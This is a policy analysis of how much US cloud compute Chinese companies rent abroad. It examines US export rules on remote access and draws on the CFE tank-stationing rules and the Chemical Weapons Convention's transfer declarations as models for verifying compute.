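*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets limits on that amount. For the upper limit, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting what American AI laboratories use, including data centers that opened as late as May 2026, leaves about 11 million. After examining Epoch AI's unnamed "other" owners more closely, King lowers the limit to about 9 million.

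Subtracting 5 million H100e for the laboratories looks about right, since Epoch AI's later estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind add up to 4.5 million at the end of 2025. King attributes the 16 million to cloud providers headquartered in the United States, but the "other" group also contains foreign providers, so the limit is looser than one for American providers alone.

Chinese companies could rent all 9 million only if every bank, university and start-up in the rest of the world rented none, which King considers unlikely. The lower limit, about 670,000 H100e, is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true figure is near it if those reports are accurate, but it works better as a floor because it leaves out any undisclosed deals. Even that floor would raise China's computing power by about 60 percent over the 1.12 million H100e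 that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners.

King's upper limit is 13 times the lower one. The Carnegie Endowment finds solid evidence of Chinese companies renting in third countries but much less information about rentals from data centers inside the United States. It thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. If so, few of the missing rentals are in American data centers, but no public record confirms this.

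### Beijing's own total

The National Data Administration's total of 1,590,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations. The reader's comment under Zakaria's article that quotes the total doesn't give the precision.

The total best fits 16-bit operations, judging by an H100's rated speeds. At 32 bits, where an H100 performs about 67 trillion operations a second, the total would equal almost 24 million H100s, more than the world stock. At 8 bits, it would equal about 800,000, fewer than the Chinese-made chips alone in Zakaria's estimate.

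The official figure probably excludes chips rented abroad. It is unclear whether officials count smuggled chips, because the figure falls between Zakaria's two estimates of the chips inside China, 1.4 million without smuggled chips and 1.8 million with them.

### How firm each total is

Counts by owner have the strongest public evidence. Vendors report their sales, large buyers report their spending, and Epoch AI can identify the owner of 78 percent of the world stock. Buying a chip also leaves a record, even if the owner later rents it out.

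Counts by location are improving fast. Three estimates for China fall between 1.6 million and 1.8 million H100e: Epoch AI's owner estimate plus smuggled chips, Zakaria's count without rentals, and the probable reading of the official figure. The first two both use Epoch AI's sales data, so they are not independent, but Beijing presumably compiled its figure from other records. Customs data should be treated with caution, because estimates of the American share differ by 18 points and servers went missing between Malaysia and China.

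Counts by user are reliable only where the user has disclosed something. OpenAI published its power capacity, so outsiders could estimate its chip count to within about 30 percent. None of the Chinese companies in these estimates has published anything similar about its rentals, and the providers keep their contracts private. Reporters can raise the lower bound one deal at a time, but they cannot reduce the upper bound without knowing who rents the remaining chips. Some providers could narrow the range on their own. For example, Oracle could remove the biggest variable in Zakaria's estimate of rentals by disclosing how many chips ByteDance uses in Johor.

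## US export rules that look at the customer's headquarters

Until November 2026, American export law gave a provider such as Oracle little reason to report how many chips a Chinese company rented from it abroad. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ("BIS" in that title is the bureau, not the Bank for International Settlements.)

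The opinion fits the way the bureau defined an export. Shipping a chip to Shanghai is an export, and so is letting someone there download controlled software. A customer in Shanghai who runs a job on a server in Johor receives neither. A provider might therefore have needed a license to bring the chips into a country, but it needed no further license to rent them out, and the bureau had no record of the tenant.

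Two later rules took account of where companies have their headquarters. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 looked mainly at the companies running data centers, while the rule in force since 19 November 2026 looks at their customers.

### Two ceilings in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could buy almost none. Most other countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia, each had a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each.

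The cap counted chips by location, with two large exceptions. It excluded small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, and chips that went to a company with a special authorization. The type of authorization depended on where the company had its headquarters.

A company based in the United States or an allied country could apply for a universal authorization to build data centers in most of the world. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the allied group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company based in a capped country could apply for a national authorization, which allowed it up to about 320,000 H100s.

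A cluster of 10,000 H100s has a total processing performance (TPP) of 158 million. If a Chinese company had rented such a cluster in Malaysia, how it was counted would have depended on who ran it.

| Provider running the cluster | Counted towards Malaysia's cap | Counted towards the provider's own limit |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company without an authorization | 158 million TPP, a fifth of the cap | no such limit |
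| Malaysian company with a national authorization | nothing | 158 million TPP of its allowance |
| American company with a universal authorization | nothing | 158 million TPP of its 7 percent for Malaysia |

The Chinese tenant does not appear in any row, so every figure would stay the same if a German company took over the lease. The Diffusion Rule capped chips by location and by owner, and neither cap depended on who rented the chips.

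The combination also meant that Malaysia's cap would not have shown how many chips Malaysia could host. An American provider with a million H100s worldwide could have put 70,000 of them there, more than the cap allowed for all unauthorized buyers combined. If the provider had doubled its worldwide fleet, its limit in Malaysia would have risen to 140,000. A Malaysian inspector who counted every chip in the building still could not have told whether the provider was over its limit, because the limit depended on how many chips the provider had in other countries.

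No government ever had to do this arithmetic. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025 (Faegre Drinker, 2025), but two days earlier the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to an update in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. The formal rescission came only in November 2026, as part of the rule on remote access.

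### Twelve million TPP, or about 760 H100s

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately while the bureau collects comments. Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", but deals with the same kinds of chips.

A supplier now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, in any country, that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to certain customers. These are entities with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. China is on that list, and the bureau counts Hong Kong as part of China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives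 the threshold for "significant" as more than 12 million aggregate TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

For Nvidia's GB200, which Epoch AI rates at 2.5 H100e, the limit is about 304 chips. Four 72-chip racks would stay below it and a fifth would exceed it. The reported clusters in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan are all well above the limit.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on the chips a customer rents and not on how long it uses them. Taken literally, 1,000 H100s rented for one afternoon would exceed it, while a five-year lease of 700 H100s would not, although it would supply more than 30 million chip-hours. It would take 760 H100s about five months to supply the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, so a patient customer could do serious training just below the limit.

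The rule's introduction leaves some doubt about whose chips to add together. It refers to computing power provided to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in others. If three unrelated Chinese firms each rent 300 H100s in the same building, the provider needs a license if their chips are added together (14.2 million TPP) but not if each firm is judged separately (4.7 million TPP). The word "aggregate" suggests adding them together, which is also how Morrison Foerster describes the threshold.

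The parent test treats a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary as Chinese, as the rules on physical shipments already do. The rule also covers "direct or indirect" access, which should include a Chinese company that rents through an unrelated Japanese reseller.

Whether the supplier needs a license depends on what it knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself just by not asking. The bureau also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. These checks would find a Chinese shareholder more easily than a Chinese company that rents through a reseller, because the reseller holds the contract with that company.

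### Linked data centers and later tenants

A provider could try to stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, so the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose a provider rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Norway and another 500 in Sweden. Each site supplies 7.9 million TPP, for a total of 15.8 million. The provider needs a license if it runs the sites as one system, but apparently not if they are separate. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would settle a similar question by the speed of the connection between machines, which an engineer can measure. Deciding whether sites share work "as a unified whole" requires more judgment.

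The test is based on connections between buildings, so it can miss a customer who uses many unconnected providers. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten such providers would have 7,000 chips, over nine times the threshold, without exceeding it at any one provider. The company would find it hard to use them all for one training run, but it could use them to serve customers or run many smaller experiments. The bureau and the ten providers might not know the total.

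Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping computing power for customers from the listed countries separate from the rest. This would make it easier for an outsider to count chips by user, because all the chips in a building with only Chinese tenants would count toward China.

Tenants can also change after the chips arrive. A data center in Malaysia might open with local customers and a year later rent most of its capacity to a Chinese company. Under the new rule, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer would need a license at that point, even if it took no part in the original purchase. The requirement still applies if a foreign manufacturer built the chips into its own servers, because the rule removes the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content.

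The bureau did this by attaching the new rule's license requirement to a "transfer", which under existing US export law includes a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country. It did not declare that renting is exporting. Wiley Rein's alert concludes that the rule materially narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it.

The rule seems not to cover chips in American data centers, which hold most of the world's computing power. If the chips never leave the United States, there is no export or foreign transfer to license, so a Chinese company could still rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without a license under this provision. The rule covers foreign data centers, where reporters have found most of the rentals, but it would not help determine how much Chinese companies rent inside the United States.

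### Existing customers and recommendation systems

Under the rule, data centers that were already providing significant computing power to customers from the listed countries before publication must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, which falls on 17 February 2027. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", which in practice probably means the threat of losing access to the next generation of American chips.

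This deadline could produce the best official evidence so far on rentals abroad, because it applies to clusters that are already running. But the bureau will hear only from operators who apply. Instead of applying, an operator might end its Chinese contracts, reduce them to just below 760 H100s or, if it has all the chips it needs, keep its tenant and accept the risk. Only ending the contracts would remove the Chinese users.

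The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos people see in online shops and on social media. The bureau says these systems do not pose the same national security threat. A Chinese social media company could rent 10,000 H100s in Norway to recommend videos without its provider needing a license, but the provider would need one if the company used the chips to train a language model.

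The exemption is hard to check because the customer could switch from one use to the other without moving or replacing any chips. The switch would count as a change of use, but a provider that rents out whole machines might recognize a large training run only afterwards, from its billing and technical records. The purpose makes no difference to a user-based total, since the company could use all 10,000 chips for training.

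### Licenses and monthly reports in five countries

A separate part of the rule now generally requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, even if no Chinese company will use them. The exemption for recommendation systems does not lift this requirement. The bureau says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement does not apply to chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided that the party shipping or transferring the chips files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

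The two parts of the rule can apply to the same data center. An American provider that opens one in Johor doesn't need a license for the destination but must file the monthly reports. If it then rents more than 12 million TPP there to a Chinese company, it needs a license because of the customer. A Malaysian provider would need a license to bring the chips in, and if it already had a Chinese customer, its application would have to address that customer too.

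This could give the United States something close to a record of chips arriving in Malaysia. License applications would cover chips for Malaysian and other foreign companies, and monthly reports would cover chips for American ones. Previously, Nvidia's chips typically needed no license to enter the country. But the record starts in November 2026, so it leaves out chips that arrived earlier, including the hundreds of thousands of H100e that Epoch AI had estimated at a single campus in Johor. To get an inventory, Malaysian or American officials would also have to count the existing chips once and then track those that owners retire or send elsewhere.

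### Why a license file is not a census of rented chips

A license file records what companies asked permission to do, which can differ a great deal from what their customers use. The rule requires a license for items destined for a data center that serves the listed customers, even in countries such as Norway, where the destination alone does not require one. Under that wording, an application might have to cover every new chip in the building, including those for other tenants.

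| Data center | H100s in the building | H100s Chinese companies use | H100s on an approved license |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, mostly local tenants | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| B, one small Chinese tenant | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| C, video recommendations only | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| D, license refused | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19,700 | 6,700 | 10,000 |

Chinese companies use 6,700 of these chips, but the approved license lists 10,000. The license includes 9,000 chips at A that serve other tenants and omits 5,700 at B and C that Chinese companies use, so its total is 3,300 too high. Counting applications instead of approvals would add 4,000 chips at D, none of which Chinese companies use.

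The same chips could also appear in the file more than once. A server maker might obtain a license to ship them to Malaysia, and the data center's owner might need another license when its tenants change. Adding up the two licenses would count the chips twice, just as adding a host's declaration to a customer state's would. Serial numbers would prevent this, but a company that applies for a license before buying the chips may not have the numbers yet.

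In the table of host and customer states, these records cover only parts of the columns for countries on the American list. A Japanese company that rents 20,000 H100s in Norway creates no record under the remote-access provision. Chinese companies that rent Huawei accelerators in a third country would probably not create one either, unless the chips fall under US rules for some other reason. A treaty body that wanted user totals for every member would have to get most of them from other sources.

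The records would also be split between the US government and many companies. License applications and monthly reports go to the government, and US law generally protects the information in license applications from public disclosure. Exporters and data centers keep the evidence from their customer checks. Malaysia would have no automatic right to any of these records, even for chips it hosts. China would have no such right either, and it could hardly ask the foreign providers that rent chips to its companies for documents written to satisfy US regulators.

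The customer checks may be the rule's most useful result for anyone who later wants to count rented chips. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) says that a data center's customer relationships and ownership information may become as important to compliance as the destination of the hardware. If operators start recording each customer's ultimate parent, they will have the information a host must supply for a two-column declaration.

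Some of these records may already exist for commercial reasons. Nvidia reportedly has a quota for its partners' non-Chinese customers. To show compliance, a partner has to sort its customers by nationality and measure how much capacity each group uses. This private count by user would be comparable with the government's only if Nvidia and the bureau defined a Chinese customer in the same way.

Host governments now also have a reason to care who rents chips in their countries. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. To avoid this, a host might start asking data centers about their tenants. It might equally prefer not to publish a large number of Chinese-rented chips, and its declarations would then become less reliable just as other states were starting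 to depend on them.

### Objections from industry

The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so much of the formal response from industry is still to come. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting mainly on the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. A higher threshold would reduce paperwork but leave more rentals out of regulators' sight. Doubling it would let a provider rent out about 1,500 H100s at each unconnected site without the customer triggering a license requirement.

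Morrison Foerster also objects to the rule's statements on the legal status of earlier data centers used remotely by companies from the listed countries, calling them significant but contestable. The dispute matters to providers that relied on the 2009 opinion. It could also affect the records, because operators may not file an application if they fear it will be read as an admission.

Bureaucracy Times questions the choice of the five countries because the rule does not give the evidence against each one. It also asks how the government will know whether enforcement is working. A count of applications would be a poor measure, since it could fall because Chinese companies had stopped renting or because providers had stopped reporting.

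The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told Stan's publication that he or she had never seen such a rule that the bureau had not written itself. The bureau's staff will still have to decide what counts as a linked data center or a recommendation system, and those decisions will determine which chips enter the file.

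### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 law behind US export controls so that the Commerce Department could regulate remote access as it does shipments. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024 and passed the bill again in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, sending it to the Senate.

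The November rule rests on the bureau's existing powers over exports and transfers and does not depend on the bill. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, called the rule an important step and said it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. Lawmakers may now see less need for the bill, although a later administration could withdraw the rule as easily as this one withdrew the Diffusion Rule.

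The two approaches would also produce different records. The rule applies to hardware that leaves the United States or changes use abroad, so its records start with a shipment or a data center. Records under a control on remote access could start with the customer and cover chips in Virginia as well as Johor. The Commerce Department would still learn how many chips a Chinese company rents only if its regulations required providers to report quantities, not just refuse customers without a license.

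## Tanks stationed abroad under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

Under American export rules, information about rented chips goes to one government. In European arms control, rival governments exchanged counts of military equipment, including equipment that one state kept on another's territory. In November 1990 the 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. American tanks were stationed in Germany and Soviet tanks in Poland, so the negotiators had to decide which country's total should include them.

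### Whose limit a stationed tank counted against

Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks in the treaty area. Its members divided that number among themselves, and each state told all the others the maximum it would hold. Under the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, an American policy research group, each state alone was responsible for keeping its holdings within that maximum. American tanks in Germany therefore counted against the American maximum, not Germany's. The United States has no territory in the treaty area, so it had to count only tanks stationed abroad, and any tank it shipped home no longer counted.

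Tanks counted toward the zone limits according to where they were stationed. Neither alliance could have more than 7,500 tanks in active units in a central zone that stretched from the Netherlands to Hungary. If the United States moved 100 of these tanks from Germany to Italy, its own total stayed the same, but NATO's total in the central zone fell by 100. One tank could count against a national maximum, an alliance total and a zone limit at the same time without being double-counted, because each total included it only once and nobody added the totals together.

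The counting rules also excluded tanks that were still in the factory, in historical collections or awaiting export, and tanks that crossed the treaty area within seven days.

### What the owner reported and what the host agreed to

Every 15 December, each state sent all the others a report on its forces as they would stand on 1 January. The treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* required national totals by type and by zone, as well as each unit's name, location with coordinates, and number of tanks of each type, down to the brigade or regiment. If a unit's holdings changed by 10 percent or more, the state had to notify the others within five days.

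Each state reported its own units wherever in the treaty area they were stationed, so the American report listed American barracks in Germany, and the German report covered only German forces. Adding up the German, American, British and other entries for Germany gave the total number of tanks there. But the host country did not have to confirm the entries for foreign forces.

As an exception, either alliance could temporarily deploy up to 459 extra tanks to the northern and southern edges of the area, with no more than 153 in any one country. Both the sending and the receiving state had to notify all the other treaty members by the start of the deployment, and again within 30 days of the withdrawal.

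A state could not station forces in another state without the host's agreement. The clause did not specify what form the agreement should take or when it lapsed.

### Who received the inspectors

Inspectors checking an American barracks in Germany entered the country at a point Germany had designated. At a site with only American equipment, the United States then acted as the inspected state. Under the *Protocol on Inspection*, an American representative led the escort team, which also included Germans unless the two governments agreed otherwise. At a shared site, each state was responsible for its own equipment.

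The treaty limited how many inspections each state had to accept. From about the fifth year, the yearly quota was 15 percent of a state's "objects of verification", mainly units and storage sites holding equipment the treaty limited. An inspection of an American unit in Germany counted against the American quota. If there were 100 such units and sites in Germany, 40 of them American, inspectors could make 15 visits a year, at most six of them to American units or sites.

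Inspectors who suspected that tanks were hidden outside declared sites could request a challenge inspection of any area up to 65 square kilometres. These inspections counted against the quota of the state whose territory was inspected, so the host was in effect responsible for undeclared areas, while the owner remained responsible for declared equipment.

### Two ceilings for one tank

By the late 1990s the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and three of its former members had joined NATO. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, described the treaty's balance between two alliances as an outdated concept. In November 1999, at a summit in Istanbul, 30 states signed a replacement for the alliance and zone limits. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) gave each state a national ceiling for its own tanks anywhere in the area. It also gave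 each state with land in the area a territorial ceiling for all tanks there, whoever owned them. (The OSCE is the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.)

| State | National ceiling (tanks) | Territorial ceiling (tanks) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 143 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 1,730 |
| United States | 1,812 | none |
| All 30 signatories | 35,574 | 36,217 |

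Suppose Germany had 3,000 tanks at home and the United States kept 1,200 there. Germany would be using 3,000 of its national ceiling of 3,444, and the United States 1,200 of its 1,812. Together the tanks would use 4,200 of Germany's territorial ceiling of 4,704. The territorial count equals the sum of the two national counts because both cover the same tanks. Adding the totals of the table's two columns would give almost 72,000 tanks, but the signatories could never have had more than 35,574, because every tank had to fit under some country's national ceiling.

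Luxembourg could have no tanks of its own but could host 143. Poland could host foreign tanks only if it kept fewer of its own at home than its national ceiling allowed. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, most states accepted territorial ceilings equal to their national ones. Hosts could exceed their territorial ceilings for exercises and temporary deployments by 153 tanks, or in some countries by 459 in exceptional circumstances, but the agreement did not define "temporary". Aircraft and helicopters had only national ceilings because NATO refused Russia's request for territorial ones.

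The host's consent had to be explicit, given in advance and still in effect. In the agreement, "headroom" meant the difference between a host's territorial ceiling and the number of its own tanks at home. In the example, Germany would have headroom for 1,704 tanks. It could authorize the United States to station 1,200 tanks within that headroom, and would have to tell all the other states the number, start date and duration.

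The country that owned the tanks and the country that hosted them would also each have reported them four times a year. The United States would have reported how many tanks it had in each country, and Germany would have reported its own tanks and those of other states on its soil. If the United States had reported 1,200 tanks in Germany and Germany had reported only 1,150 American tanks, every signatory could have seen the difference of 50. A declaration with one column for the chips a country hosts and another for the chips it uses abroad would allow the same cross-check.

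According to the Arms Control Association (1999), NATO's members, including the three new ones, held 16,540 tanks on 1 January 1999, well below their combined proposed national ceilings of 19,096. Each country reported the tanks it owned, so an American tank in Germany was counted once. If host countries had also reported the foreign tanks on their soil, tanks that members stationed in each other's countries would have been counted twice.

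### Russian forces in Georgia and Moldova

The 1999 agreement needed ratification by all 30 signatories and never entered into force. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it, and Ukraine did not deposit its ratification documents. NATO's members would not ratify until Russia met political commitments, made alongside the agreement, about its forces and equipment abroad. According to RFE/RL, Russia had pledged in Istanbul to set a timetable for closing its remaining bases in Georgia and to withdraw its forces from Moldova completely.

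Russia and NATO largely agreed on the count. In 2002 Russia declared that it was within the new limits, and NATO accepted this but still insisted on the withdrawals. Russian tanks in Moldova would have counted against Russia's national ceiling whether or not Moldova wanted them there. The agreement also required the host to report foreign tanks "actually present" on its territory, so Moldova could have declared tanks it had never agreed to host.

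Russia in turn complained that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had joined NATO without any limits on their weapons. The 1990 treaty did not allow new members, so they had to wait for the 1999 agreement to take effect. In December 2007 Russia stopped exchanging data and accepting inspections.

The 2008 war made consent even harder to settle. Russia recognized two breakaway regions of Georgia, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states, and the Arms Control Association noted that the other 55 members of the OSCE did not. Russia could now treat those regions' consent as sufficient, while Georgia regarded the land as its own. Talks on reviving the system stalled in 2011, partly because Russia would not accept the principle of host consent.

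NATO members kept sending Russia their data until late 2011, almost four years after Russia stopped sending its own. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, and NATO members then suspended the treaty. NATO said it "would be unsustainable" for them to comply while Russia did not (Kyiv Independent, *NATO suspends European Conventional Armed Forces treaty after Russia's withdrawal*). Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg called their suspension reversible. Kazakhstan gave notice of its own suspension in December 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

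The treaty therefore still formally exists, but most of its members no longer apply it. On 5 December 2026, the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil reported in *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* that a senior Russian negotiator considered talks with the West on conventional arms unworkable for now.

### Applying the rules to rented chips

Territorial ceilings would suit data centers well. The hypothetical host H has 100,000 chips, of which its own companies use 40,000. If H accepted a territorial ceiling of 120,000, it would have room for 80,000 chips used by foreign companies. It could authorize 45,000 for C's companies and 15,000 for P's and still have 20,000 to offer. A country with few AI companies but many data centers would resemble Luxembourg, with a low national ceiling and a higher territorial one.

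Site-by-site reports would also work for AI chips, since large clusters are in buildings with addresses, and the treaty shows that rival states will exchange coordinates and equipment counts for individual sites. The treaty's division of responsibility for inspections seems useful too. The provider could answer for the chips it has declared, and the host for any place where inspectors suspect there are more.

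National ceilings are harder to adapt to chips because a tank's owner and user are normally the same army. At Glomfjord, the chips' owner and user are companies from different states, so a chip treaty would have to specify which state's ceiling the 2,304 chips count toward. The CFE Treaty's negotiators never faced this choice, so the treaty offers no guidance on it.

The inspection rules also depended on the owner having soldiers at the site who could escort inspectors and answer their questions. ByteDance can use the chips in Norway without having any staff there, so Nscale would have to receive the inspectors.

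Reports would have to work differently for chips that change users quickly. A brigade takes days or weeks to move, so quarterly totals and five days' notice of large changes were good enough. If a data center rented out 2,304 chips by the hour, a 10 percent rule would require a new report whenever customers from one state took or released 231 chips, which could happen several times a day. Dedicated clusters on multi-year contracts are much more like stationed tanks. For hourly rentals, states could report average use over a quarter.

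Host consent could work for large, long rentals. Approving every virtual machine would be impractical, but a host could require approval above a threshold such as the 12 million TPP in the American rule. The host would have more power to enforce its decision than Georgia or Moldova had over Russian forces, because it could cut off the chips' electricity.

The host would still have to know whose use of the chips it was approving. Moldova knew whose army was on its territory, but Australia could approve Datasection's 10,000 chips in Sydney for NowNaw, the Japanese company that signed the contract, without considering Tencent, the reported user.

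## Mismatched import and export declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The 1999 agreement on tanks would have let its signatories compare an owner's report with a host's, but it never took effect. Governments already make this kind of comparison for chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows its 193 members to trade many chemicals that could go into them, because industry needs those chemicals too. Both the exporting and the importing state declare the trade to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The two declarations do not match for about 70 percent of larger transfers.

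### How the secretariat compares the two sides

The convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while companies often make Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities (UK government, 2025). By 31 March each state declares its trade for the previous calendar year. For Schedule 3, the form in the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) has a separate block for each partner country. State A therefore reports one total for its exports of a chemical to state B, and B reports one total for its imports of that chemical from A. These paired totals resemble the two-column declaration for chips.

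The OPCW's secretariat compares the amounts declared by the exporting and importing states. According to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019), it records a "transfer discrepancy" when the difference exceeds the threshold for that chemical. The threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne for Schedule 2 chemicals, depending on their group. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) notes that a discrepancy also occurs when one state declares more than the threshold and the other declares nothing.

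Because the margin is a fixed weight, it allows a larger percentage difference for small flows than for large ones. If A declares 60 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and B declares 31, the figures count as matching, although one is about half the other. Declarations of 3,000 and 2,965 tonnes count as mismatched, although they differ by only about 1 percent.

### How often the figures disagree

The table covers six of the seven years from 2017 to 2023. The figures for 2019 come from the Stimson Center, and the rest come from OPCW annual reports (OPCW 2019, 2021, 2022, 2024, 2025).

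| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | Discrepancies | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,706 | 829 | 546 | 66% | 83 |
| 2018 | 1,700 | 841 | 577 | 69% | 90 |
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2020 | 1,574 | 823 | 613 | 74% | 94 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The share rose until 2020 and then fell slightly, but never returned to the 2017 level. Of the 546 discrepancies in 2017, 163 involved Schedule 2 chemicals and 383 involved Schedule 3 chemicals. The table lists the number of discrepancies, not the tonnage involved, so it doesn't show how much of the trade is in doubt.

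Declarations of Schedule 1 transfers match far better. Both sides notified and declared 28 of 29 transfers in 2023 and nine of ten in 2022. States must notify the secretariat of each transfer 30 days ahead, so the comparison is between single shipments instead of annual totals. The transfers are also easier to track because there are so few of them, and the quantities are tiny (about 0.3 grams in all of 2017). A compute agreement could probably adopt the same notification rule for large dedicated clusters by having host and customer states give separate notice of each contract.

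### Errors in units and names

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the causes that states can choose from when they answer a letter about a discrepancy. No government has compared declarations of rented chips, so the equivalent causes suggested here for cloud rentals are inferences.

Drafting errors are among the most frequent causes of mismatches. An official may enter litres instead of kilograms, or kilograms instead of tonnes. Even a correct number can be misread, because "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. For chips, the likely confusion is between physical chips, racks and H100e. A host that counts 1,000 GB200s and a customer state that reports 2,500 H100e would be describing the same hardware.

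States also report chemicals under the wrong name. In one of the OPCW's examples, State A declares 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and State B declares 20, a difference of 35 tonnes. State A then discovers that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical. The corrected difference is 15 tonnes, which is within the margin. One such mistake can produce two discrepancies, one for each chemical.

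The same could happen with chips if a customer changes models after signing. Datasection's customer switched its Sydney order from B200s to B300s. If Australia declared 10,000 B300s and the customer state worked from the original contract, a comparison would show 10,000 B300s declared only by Australia and 10,000 B200s declared only by the customer state.

### Mixtures and thresholds

Some states declare the full weight of a mixture instead of the weight of the listed chemical in it. A host could make a similar mistake by reporting a whole eight-chip server when a foreign customer rents only three of its chips.

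Two states can also declare different amounts without either making a mistake, because they apply different limits to mixtures. The convention's members need not declare mixtures that contain 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, or of the Schedule 2 group with the 1-tonne threshold, but they may set a stricter limit at home. In the OPCW's example, State A declares mixtures above 10 percent and reports 25.8 tonnes, while State B uses the 30 percent limit and reports 21 tonnes. The 4.8-tonne difference exceeds the 1-tonne margin. Counts of chips shared by several customers could differ in the same way if one state counted any chip that a foreign company used for at least a tenth of the time and another counted only those used for at least a third.

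Two states can declare different totals for the same trade even when they use the same threshold. The convention requires a state to add up all its companies' trade before applying the threshold, but some states apply it to each company separately. If states A and B both apply a 1-tonne threshold this way, A might report 1.2 tonnes and B 2.6, because some of the trade may be split among firms in A that each fall below the threshold but go through larger firms in B.

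Cloud rental seems especially prone to this error. If a host country applied the American threshold of about 760 H100s to each provider separately, it would declare nothing for a Chinese company that rented 700 from each of ten providers. China would declare 7,000 if it added up the company's contracts first.

### Shipments at the end of the year

If a ship leaves state A in December and reaches state B in January, A declares the cargo in one year and B in the next. This creates a discrepancy in both years, although both declarations are correct. Once a state gives this as the cause, the secretariat deducts the quantity from both discrepancies, and neither state has to amend its declaration.

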